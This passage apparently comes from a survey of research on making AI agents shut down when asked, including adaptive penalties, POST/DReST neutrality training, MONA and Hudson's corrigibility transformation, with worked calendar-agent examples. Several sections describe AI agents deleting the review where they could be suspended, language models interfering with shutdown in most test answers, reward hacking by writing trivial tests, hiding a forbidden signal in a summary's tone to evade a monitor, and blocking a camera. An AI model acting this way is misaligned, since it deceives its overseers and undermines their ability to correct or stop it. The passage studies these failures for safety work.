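| 3 | 0.16 | 0.724 | 0.752 | 0.500 | Move | 0.16 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.14 |

After one more harmless week, $\lambda$ is 0.12 and deleting the review scores higher again, 0.768 to 0.764. The agent deletes it in week 5, $\lambda$ rises to 0.30, and nine harmless weeks lower it to 0.12. From then on, the agent deletes the review every tenth week, which is exactly the 10% that the target allows. People decide at this review whether to suspend the agent, so deleting it is more serious than deleting an ordinary meeting, for which that rate might be acceptable.

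### The bound on the average loss

Adding up the first $T$ updates and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t=\alpha+\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta T}$$

so the average loss can exceed the target only if $\lambda$ has grown. But $\lambda$ can't grow forever. Above some level $\bar\lambda$, the penalty outweighs every candidate's advantage in utility and the agent always chooses the baseline. The baseline causes no loss, so $\lambda$ then falls. It can therefore never rise above $\bar\lambda+\eta$, provided it doesn't start higher, and this gives the theorem:

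$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{T}$$

In the calendar example $\bar\lambda$ is 1, because moving the meeting gains 0.3 in utility for a penalty of 0.3. The bound is 70% after 10 weeks and 10.6% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary picks.

The proof assumes that the baseline never causes a loss and that every other candidate has a penalty above zero. If each overseer scored deleting the review the same as waiting, no value of $\lambda$ would deter the agent. If the scores for the two actions differed by only 0.01 in total, $\lambda$ would have to reach 40.

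The theorem doesn't require good overseers. Even if their scores were meaningless, as long as they differed from the baseline's, $\lambda$ would rise until the agent caused few enough losses, though by then the agent might do little except follow the baseline. Better overseers let the agent do more useful work at the same loss rate.

### Tests in games and a gridworld

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks ethical violations such as lying, stealing and killing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned a utility to each available action. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as five overseers, one each for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The figures are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

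| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In the first game, a 10% target halved the violations and reduced the reward by less than the reported spread between runs. In the second, the same target reduced the reward by nearly a quarter. On 300 coding tasks, the rate at which the system accepted harmful changes also stayed within 4 percentage points of each target, though the agent solved fewer tasks.

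These results are better than the theorem guarantees. With the settings used in the games and $\bar\lambda$ taken to be 1, the bound for a 10% target after 100 steps would be 21%, which is about the rate in the first game without any penalty.

The games are also a fairly easy test, because the software always had a loss to learn from. A separate call to Sonnet counted the violations in each action. These counts determined both the loss and the baseline, which was the action with the fewest violations. The experiment therefore shows that the method can keep avoidable violations, as counted by Sonnet, near a target, but not how well it handles harm that Sonnet misses.

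A gridworld experiment compared the self-adjusting $\lambda$ with a fixed one. The agent had to reach a goal without harming wildlife, which was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. At nearly equal rates of harm (22.9% of steps with the adjusting $\lambda$ and 22.5% with the fixed one), the adjusting version earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed version 62. In one winter run, the agent with the fixed $\lambda$ stood still for 33 steps in a row, while the other never waited longer than 12. Because the overseers were true action values, as in the original AUP, the experiment supports adjusting $\lambda$ but not replacing action values with the scores of other models.

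### How an action looks and what it makes possible

In a lay summary of *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers describe the overseers' combined opinion as a measure of "how risky an action looks". AUP penalizes avoiding shutdown because that changes what the agent can achieve afterwards, but scores for honesty or consideration have no such link to shutdown.

Suppose the calendar agent renames the review "Hold", and the administrators skip it. Both overseers might classify the change as a trivial edit and score it 0.85, which would make the penalty only 0.1. Action values for other goals would rise about as much as if the agent had deleted the review, because in both cases the agent would still be running the following month.

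The absolute value in the formula, which let AUP penalize gains in ability, also loses much of its purpose. If the baseline scores 0.6 for honesty, a candidate that scores 0.9 gets the same penalty as one that scores 0.3. This matters little when the baseline is already near the top of every scale, as it probably was in the games. AUP's argument about impact in many small steps doesn't carry over either, since the sum of an overseer's scores for fifty separate edits needn't reflect their combined impact.

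Using overseers' scores helps with AUP's second-machine loophole, because overseers can score the action of building the machine if they recognize what it is for. But if developers trained the agent against those scores, they would reward it for making harmful actions look like the baseline.

### Scores that depend on later consequences

The formula accepts any number as a score, so developers could ask an overseer to rate how easily the administrators could still suspend the agent next month. How well the penalty protected their ability to shut the agent down would then depend on the accuracy of the overseer's forecast. Two other lines of work suggest scores that rely less on a model's judgment.

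*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-written table of which actions undo which. An action scores close to 1 if another action can reverse it exactly, less if it can be only partly reversed, such as a booking with a cancellation fee, and 0 if it is irreversible. The software blocks any action that scores below 0.80 and can identify the table entry that caused the refusal. The method resembles relative reachability because the score depends on whether the agent can return to its earlier state. The researchers tested six models on airline, retail and telecom customer service, and average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. As they point out, reward is a poor measure of prevented harm, but a drop in reward does show how much the blocking reduces task performance. The table also covers only the records themselves, so it would treat deleting a calendar entry as reversible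 even if a review was missed before the entry was restored.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, come closer to what AUP measured. From records of many runs, they estimate how much an agent's current action $a_t$ affects the state $s_*$ it reaches some time later:

$$I(a_t;s_*\mid s_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(s_*\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(s_*\mid s_t)}\right]$$

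The value is 0 if the action makes no difference to what follows, and 1 bit if two equally likely actions lead to two entirely different futures. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.09, although the estimator was given no information that logging in was important. The true quantity can't be negative on average, but the estimate can.

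This measure could in principle detect an agent gaining control of something. But it needs records of many similar runs, so it would be least reliable for an action nobody has seen before. In another test, weaker models scored higher because they invented invalid commands and received varied error messages. The measure also misses influence over what other people believe and decide, so it would miss the effect of renaming the review. Song and colleagues used it to evaluate agents, not to choose their actions.

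### Baselines, losses and rare disasters

An obvious baseline for an office agent is to ask before acting. In a SABench experiment, telling three models to ask before any external change, or any change to something the user hadn't named, cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%. It also lowered the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points. Asking can also do harm, because a deadline may pass before anybody replies.

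Losses are harder to supply. If someone has listed the permitted changes, as in SABench, a program can detect every violation, but the scaffold could then block all other changes and would hardly need a penalty. The penalty is most useful when nobody can write such a list, and in that case someone has to notice the harm. Overman and Bayati prove that a limited delay in reporting losses, or random errors that average out, matter less over time. Consistent errors continue to matter: if the people checking miss half of all violations, the method can hold the recorded rate at 10% while the true rate is 20%.

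The method also needs at least one acceptable candidate besides the baseline. Otherwise, with a high enough $\lambda$, the agent stays safe but gets no work done.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend also monitoring individual actions. One catastrophe in 1,000 steps is an average loss of only 0.001, far below a 10% target. $\lambda$ rises only after a recorded loss. While nothing goes wrong, it falls by $\eta\alpha$ at every step, so the penalty gradually weakens even if $\lambda$ starts high. Unless developers set a floor at zero, $\lambda$ eventually turns negative and rewards actions for differing from the baseline. An agent that permanently escaped correction could cause this itself, because $\lambda$ would keep falling if nobody were left to record the loss.

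## Training a network to be neutral about when it is shut down

A penalty applied from outside limits what an agent does but doesn't change the network's preferences. Another approach is to train the network until it has no preference about when it is shut down. Trainers need only the usual task score and a record of how long each run lasted, so they don't have to read or edit a utility function.

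### Why ordinary preferences lead to interference

The approach grew out of a negative result. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents that can affect a shutdown button. In the first, as Thorstad restates it, the agent can leave the button alone or make a press less or more likely. The agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

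The coffee robot behaved this way because it maximized a utility function. The theorem is more general and covers any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It favours higher chances of better outcomes.
- It doesn't mind a shift of probability between outcomes that it ranks equally.
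- It plans by predicting what it will choose later.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, only about what follows.

An agent with no preference about being shut down might leave the shutdown button alone, but a small change to either option can end its indifference. Suppose the calendar agent is exactly indifferent between being suspended on Friday and working another month. If the month then offers one more duplicate to delete, the agent prefers to keep running. Utility indifference restores the tie by recalculating the agent's compensation. The alternative is to drop the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. Completeness roughly means that when an agent has no preference between two options, any improvement to one of them creates a preference.

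Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request could change an AI agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may end badly, as in the off-switch game. Also, once asked to shut down, an agent that respects people's wishes won't be indifferent between complying and tampering with the button, so it breaks the last of the six conditions. Thornley argues that developers would find it hard to train an aversion to tampering. Thorstad answers that they would need to train one only if the agent were already inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

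The theorem alone doesn't show that capable agents will resist shutdown. But Thorstad's answer relies on the agent caring about what people want, and people need a shutdown button most when training has failed to make it care. An agent could also interfere before anyone makes a request.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is the whole course of an agent's run, from its first step until shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

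1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

Suppose the calendar agent can fix 40 entries before a suspension this Friday, or run until next Friday and fix either 90 or 100. A POST agent always chooses 100 over 90. But it chooses at random between 40 and 90, and also between 40 and 100. No single utility function fits these choices, because it would have to satisfy

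$$u(40)=u(90),\qquad u(40)=u(100),\qquad u(100)>u(90)$$

The agent instead has a separate ranking for each length. Even a huge improvement doesn't make it prefer one length to another, so, unlike with utility indifference, nobody has to calculate compensation.

An agent can satisfy POST even if its rankings of runs of the same length are badly wrong, for example if it cares only about paperclips. Thornley therefore presents the proposal as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to make an agent want what people want and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. POST should be easier to train because it is simple and a trainer can easily observe how long a run lasted. Nobody has yet compared how well POST and other safety conditions carry over to new situations.

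One worry is that somebody could lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades until it paid for something it could have had for free. The agent might then complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such traps by making a plan and sticking to it.

### From POST to Neutrality+

Thornley argues that choosing at random between run lengths won't lead an agent to resist shutdown half the time once it is in use, because a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Whether it resists or allows shutdown, every length has some probability, and its choice changes only those probabilities.

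Thornley also assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, somebody who likes every flavour on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally won't bribe the owner to bias the spin. Together with this assumption and a few other conditions, POST implies Neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different trajectory lengths.

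Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about paperclips:

| Action | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases, so it allows shutdown.

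Neutrality doesn't settle a choice in which one action is better before an early shutdown and the other before a late one. Long-term investments are like this. With further assumptions, Thornley proves a stronger condition called Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses $X$ over $Y$ whenever

$$\sum_l u_l(X\mid l)\;>\;\sum_l u_l(Y\mid l)$$

Here $u_l$ is the agent's utility function for trajectories of length $l$. An expected-utility maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that length given the action. The neutral agent leaves those probabilities out, so it gains nothing by changing them.

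Suppose one action earns $1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and $3 later. If shutdown comes early, the first action earns $1 in total and the second earns nothing. If shutdown comes late, the first earns $1 and the second earns $3. Adding the totals for the two shutdown times gives $2 for the first action and $3 for the second, so the agent chooses the second.

The agent behaves as if it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment, though it may know that it can. Developers can scale the different $u_l$ during training so that the agent plans as if early shutdown were likely or unlikely. Armstrong's and Holtman's indifferent agents, by contrast, plan as if nobody will ever press the button.

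### When a neutral agent might still resist

The proof covers situations in which resisting shutdown costs the agent something. For every way of resisting, there must be a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for every trajectory length and better for at least one. Thornley expects this to be true almost always, because resistance uses time, energy and computing power, but discusses several exceptions:

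- The agent might block shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that happened to be the best site. Designers can reduce this risk by providing several independent ways to shut it down.
- It might create new agents to help with its work, and POST doesn't guarantee that these will be neutral. Thornley expects it to copy itself, since that is easy and the copies would be neutral too. Training a different kind of agent would be harder and easier for people to notice.
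- It might reason that if it resisted and survived, it must be powerful enough to make many more paperclips. It could then choose to resist, but it would spend as little as possible on resisting and would almost certainly fail.
- It might try to arrange when shutdown happens, as in the coin problem that affected utility indifference. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a longer run will be profitable. The agent could build a robot that resists shutdown only if the result is good. In Thornley's example, this raises average earnings from $2.50 to $3.33 in trajectories that end late and leaves them at $2 in those that end early. A neutral agent builds the robot if it is free. If it costs $1, the sum for the two lengths falls from 4.5 to 3.3, so the agent doesn't build it.

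Neutrality+ therefore reduces the coin problem but does not eliminate it. How often an agent resists depends on how much it must give up to do so, and developers would have to keep that amount high.

### A reward that falls with repetition

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't teach an agent to choose at random. If the agent can see its full situation, some fixed choice always earns at least as much reward as choosing at random. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), a reward that falls when the agent repeats a trajectory length.

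The agent goes through the same small environment many times and can't remember its earlier runs. For a coin worth $c$, it receives

$$\lambda^{\,n-E/k}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

where

- $m$ is the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose
- $n$ is the number of earlier runs of that length
- $E$ is the number of earlier runs of any length
- $k$ is the number of lengths available
- $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

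Dividing by $m$ makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one. The factor in front is above 1 if the agent has chosen this run length less often than average, and below 1 if more often.

Suppose there are two lengths, $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the agent always collects everything it can:

| Run | Length chosen | Earlier runs of that length | Reward | Reward for the other length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
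| 1 | Long | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Long | 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | Long | 2 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | Short | 0 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| 5 | Short | 1 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 6 | Long | 3 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Over 32 runs, an agent that always chose the long length would earn about 15.9 in total, while one that tossed a coin before each run would earn about 32.7 on average. Alternating between the lengths would earn 32.9, but the agent can't do this because it doesn't know which run it is in. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in the time available.

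They measure these two abilities separately. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

$$\text{Usefulness}=\sum_l P(l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C\mid l]}{\max \mathbb{E}[C\mid l]}$$

Here $P(l)$ is the probability that the agent chooses length $l$, $C$ is the value of the coins it collects, and the maximum is over all possible policies. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is:

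$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

With two lengths, Neutrality is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one, 0.72 for one that splits its choices 80–20, and 1 for one that splits them evenly.

Suppose an agent can reach a coin worth 2 on a short run and a coin worth 4 on a long one. An agent that always takes the long run and collects the 4 scores 1 on Usefulness and 0 on Neutrality. An agent that chooses the length at random and then takes the better coin it can reach scores 1 on both measures, although it collects only 3 on average.

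### Gridworld agents and language models

These early experiments tested agents in the same gridworld they had trained in. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 small gridworlds containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. They then tested the networks on 200 new gridworlds.

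| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, conventional reward | 0.67 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, conventional reward | 0.64 | 0 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

In the new gridworlds, the DReST agents were more useful than the conventional agents, by 11% with PPO and 17% with A2C (18% in the April version of the paper). The conventional agents did better in the gridworlds they had trained on, so the researchers suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from overfitting.

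Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned language models. They later found that some of their results partly reflected the order of the options in the prompts. In a revision announced in October 2026, they used larger models, randomized the order and let the models reason briefly before answering. The new results cover Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b.

Most of the 2,048 training prompts asked the model to choose both when it would be shut down and how well it would do a task. In one prompt, the model could produce an analysis scoring 5 or 3 out of 10 before an early shutdown, or 9 or 7 before a late one. DReST trains the model to choose at random between the 5 and the 9. On new kinds of task, the four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on Neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 after fine-tuning with a conventional reward. All scored at least 0.99 on Usefulness.

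A harder test used uncertain outcomes, which the training prompts never included. In one prompt, the model has a 65% chance of being shut down early and a 35% chance of being shut down late. It can write a case brief that would score 3 if shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. It can also write a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but this takes time and lowers the two scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximizes expected score writes it. A neutral agent doesn't, because the script lowers its score whether shutdown comes early or late.

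The table shows how often the models accepted such a loss to delay shutdown. In a follow-up test, interfering raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Conventional reward | DReST | Small gain: conventional reward | Small gain: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
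| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST reduced interference in all four models, but on the main test they still interfered in about two-thirds or more of their answers. A fully neutral agent would never interfere. Training on outcomes that were certain therefore carried over only partly to uncertain ones, and the models are some way from satisfying the theorem.

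The reduction doesn't seem to come from the models choosing more randomly in general. The DReST models still chose to interfere in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved the work, but in at most 8% when it lowered both the quality of the work and the expected score. They almost never gave anything up to bring shutdown forward. On the small-gain test, two of the models interfered less than half the time, which a drift towards 50–50 choices couldn't explain. However, the researchers couldn't compare DReST with another method that made the models equally random, because they didn't have one.

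The models also chose only between written options and didn't have to recognize a threat of shutdown while doing something else. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that use computers and the web.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents perform worse whenever a longer run would be valuable. If a short run collects 1 coin and a long run collects 100, a POST agent chooses between them at random and averages about 50, yet it gets a perfect Usefulness score. Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. The tax dodger overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely.

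Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that such reasoning is a mistake only for someone who would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run. This reply supports the claim that the agent is consistent, but the agent's owner may well prefer the longer run.

The coin example also exaggerates how random the agent would be in practice, since an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ doesn't toss a coin between resisting and allowing shutdown. It can make long-term investments and, if "shutdown" means receiving a particular signal, it can use resources to avoid other kinds of harm, such as being hit by a car.

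But the agent ignores how its conduct affects its chance of shutdown. In another of Thornley's examples, it can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing brings a 99% chance of shutdown and working a 1% chance, and if the agent keeps running, it earns another $100. The expected totals are $100 for working and $3 for stealing. A neutral agent steals, because it ends up with an extra dollar whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley answers that the agent will then let people shut it down and retrain it not to steal. This works for mistakes that people can notice and tolerate, since retraining doesn't undo the damage.

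A commenter on *The shutdown problem incomplete preferences as a solution*, an earlier account of the proposal, points out that such agents would have to plan for absurd situations, such as people leaving them running after they had done something terrible. The same problem seems to arise when a shutdown command has a small chance of failing. Suppose the calendar agent learns that it will be suspended in an hour, with a 0.1% chance that the suspension fails. It can finish a job worth 3, or prepare next month's calendar, which is worth 10 if the agent is still running and nothing otherwise. If the agent gives equal weight to being suspended and to running longer, finishing the job scores 3 + 3 = 6 and preparing the calendar scores 0 + 10 = 10. The agent doesn't resist suspension, but it spends the hour on work that will almost certainly be wasted. Giving longer runs less weight would fix this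 case, but would also make the agent prepare too little for future work when nobody was about to suspend it.

The commenter also expects agents to deceive people because deception helps with the task, and to delay their shutdown as a side effect. If the calendar agent can fix more entries by hiding a mistake from the administrators, no matter when it is shut down, then neutrality gives it no reason to disclose the mistake. Extra off switches don't help if nobody knows there is a reason to use them. The indifferent agent in Carey and Everitt's manipulation example had the same weakness.

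## Short-sighted training and rewards computed as if updates were refused

DReST changes the reward so that an agent becomes indifferent to how long it runs. MONA and Hudson's corrigibility transformation also change the reward. MONA rewards each action before anyone has seen its consequences. The corrigibility transformation scores each action as if the agent were going to refuse a shutdown, then adds a small bonus for not refusing. Neither method requires finding an objective or a plan inside the network.

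### Rewarding one step at a time

Some harmful strategies need at least two steps. For example, the calendar agent might rename the review "Hold" this week and delete all the holds next week. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach this even if nobody rewards the renaming, because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking.

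MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step $i$, it leaves out all later rewards and favours actions that increase

$$r_i^I+r_i^A$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r_i^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or a written rule, but its estimate must not depend on the action's observed consequences.

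Suppose that moving the project meeting earns a reward of 0.6 immediately. Renaming the review earns nothing immediately, but lets the agent earn 1 next week by deleting the holds. Ignoring discounting, ordinary training credits the renaming with 1 and therefore reinforces it over moving the meeting. With MONA, an overseer who sees no use in renaming the review gives it 0, even without recognizing the trick, so training reinforces moving the meeting instead.

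In a causal influence diagram of ordinary training, arrows run from the action to the current state, from there to every later state, and from each state to a reward, so the agent can have an incentive to control later states. MONA leaves the later rewards out of the objective for the current step, so no path runs from the action through a later state to anything in that objective. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to control anything after the current step. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, so it could gain by making a bad action look good.

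MONA resembles a path-specific objective in which the protected part of the world is the entire future. But in a path-specific objective, the forecast must not depend on the agent's action. MONA's overseer judges the action, so the agent still gets credit for useful long-term effects that the overseer foresees. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the recommender trained on another model's predictions of clicks is a special case of MONA.

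### Three experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings and gave both methods the same feedback. In the first two settings, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each task had two steps.

In the programming task, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for instance, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. MONA's agent earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both results held across ten random seeds. The researchers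 had prompted the model to program badly so that training had something to improve, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

In the loan task, the agent summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is about what the MONA agent scored. The ordinary agent scored more and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English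 one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

The monitor doesn't seem to have caused this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid them in the tone. They suspect the model tended not to mention nationality before this training.

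The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both for a double reward. The researchers varied the training horizon, which is the number of future steps that training considers. Agents trained with a short horizon and accurate approval pushed in one box, while agents trained with a long horizon blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but some horizons still gave good performance without cheating. MONA also eliminated cheating in an agent that initially blocked the camera every time.

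The approval in this gridworld came from a policy that already did the task as intended, so the experiment assumed an overseer who knew what good behaviour looked like. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a weaker overseer. In the data released with the original experiment, agents cheated in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training, while agents trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes. Heath replaced the ideal approval with simple classifiers that estimated how likely each action was to lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

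This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that rarely achieves anything has few chances to cheat. Heath also ran most configurations only once. The classifiers had learned from examples of cheating, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognize cheating.

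### What MONA costs and what it misses

An overseer who bases approval on how things turned out can end up rewarding the agent for hidden signals. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent learned to sway the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, so nationality affected the decisions again. A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that anything was wrong. Decoupled approval doesn't prevent this if the approval comes from outcomes.

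MONA also doesn't address cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Developers therefore need to choose steps small enough that the overseer can judge each one and no single step can do unacceptable harm. Even then, an agent may stumble into the first step of a longer trick because that step earns approval for some other reason.

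How much performance MONA sacrifices depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer has perfect foresight, MONA produces the best possible policy. If the approval correctly measures how well a particular expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But the agent gets no credit for a plan whose merits nobody can see in advance. AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to top players until later in the game, and an overseer would probably have discouraged it. In 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could still notice and correct most reward hacking.

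MONA helps with shutdown because training doesn't reward an agent for still running later. An agent that disabled its off switch would gain only if the overseer approved. The disadvantage is that the agent has to rely on the overseer for all its foresight.

### A forecast in which the agent refuses

Developers could avoid that disadvantage by letting the agent forecast the value of its own actions. But an agent that expects to be shut down will forecast a low value, so it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown. Hudson changes what the agent forecasts. The method, which first appeared in October 2025 and has since been revised, has three parts:

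1. The agent can refuse any update at no cost. It decides whether to refuse at the same time as it chooses an action. An update can be a shutdown or a change of goal.
2. Training rewards each action by the total future reward the agent would expect if it took that action and refused any update. The agent receives this reward whether or not it actually refuses.
3. The agent receives a small bonus, $\delta$, for accepting.

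In symbols, the reward for action $a$ is

$$R_C(s,a,i)=Q(s,a,\text{refuse})+\delta\,i$$

where $i$ is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them. As in MONA, later rewards don't feed back, so the agent cares only about $R_C$ for the action it is taking.

In Hudson's first gridworld, reaching the goal is worth 32, each step reduces that value by 5%, and the bonus is 8. A tile on the way requests a shutdown 90% of the time, but the agent can first press a button that disables the tile. Suppose the goal is 5 steps away by the direct route and 9 via the button, and treat each route as a single choice. The direct route is then worth $32 \times 0.95^5 = 24.8$ if the agent keeps running, and the longer one is worth $32 \times 0.95^9 = 20.2$.

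| Option | Expected value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Go straight, accept | 10% of 24.8 = 2.5 | 24.8 + 8 = 32.8 |
| Press the button, refuse | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Press the button, accept | 20.2 | 20.2 + 8 = 28.2 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight and refuses to shut down. If it couldn't refuse, it would press the button, because 20.2 is more than 2.5. Being able to refuse makes pressing the button a waste of time. The transformed reward then makes refusing unattractive too, so the agent goes straight and accepts shutdown. It gets the bonus whether or not a shutdown request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

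### Indifference without a separate world model

This is a new form of utility indifference, because the agent still receives the value it would have expected from carrying on. Soares and colleagues calculate that value from a utility function and a world model, while Hudson takes it from a critic, an extra output of the agent's own network trained to predict future reward. The network doesn't have to separate prediction from valuation, because the formula uses only the critic's final number.

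The agent also imagines a different event in each method. In the older formula, it assumes that nobody presses the button, so it could gain by arranging a press after an unlucky coin toss. In the newer one, it assumes that it will refuse the update. It learns nothing about the coin from that assumption, so it has no reason to arrange a press. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson's less formal account, emphasizes that the agent really can refuse, so developers can check the forecast against what happens when it does.

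Other weaknesses of indifference remain. The agent would still accept the sealed bet on its own shutdown, because it always forecasts that it will keep running. It also has no reason to prepare for a safe shutdown. Hudson acknowledges that the method covers only obedience, and that any concern for keeping people informed or making shutdown harmless would have to come from the original goal. Developers must still ensure that the agent loses something by interfering with the button, as Holtman recommended.

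Hudson's main theorem applies to any goal that doesn't value preventing updates for its own sake. It has two parts:

- The transformed goal is corrigible. This means that the agent's best actions would stay the same if updates sent through the designated channels were certain to have no effect.
- Until the first update request, the agent achieves as much of the original goal as an agent pursuing that goal directly. This part assumes that the world responds to what the agent does and not to which goal it has.

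The agent may still resist updates that arrive outside the proper channels, so developers have to define those channels broadly enough. According to Hudson's summary, the ICML 2026 version of the paper adds that no other corrigible goal would perform better. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it also gains nothing from actions that alter its own goal or beliefs.

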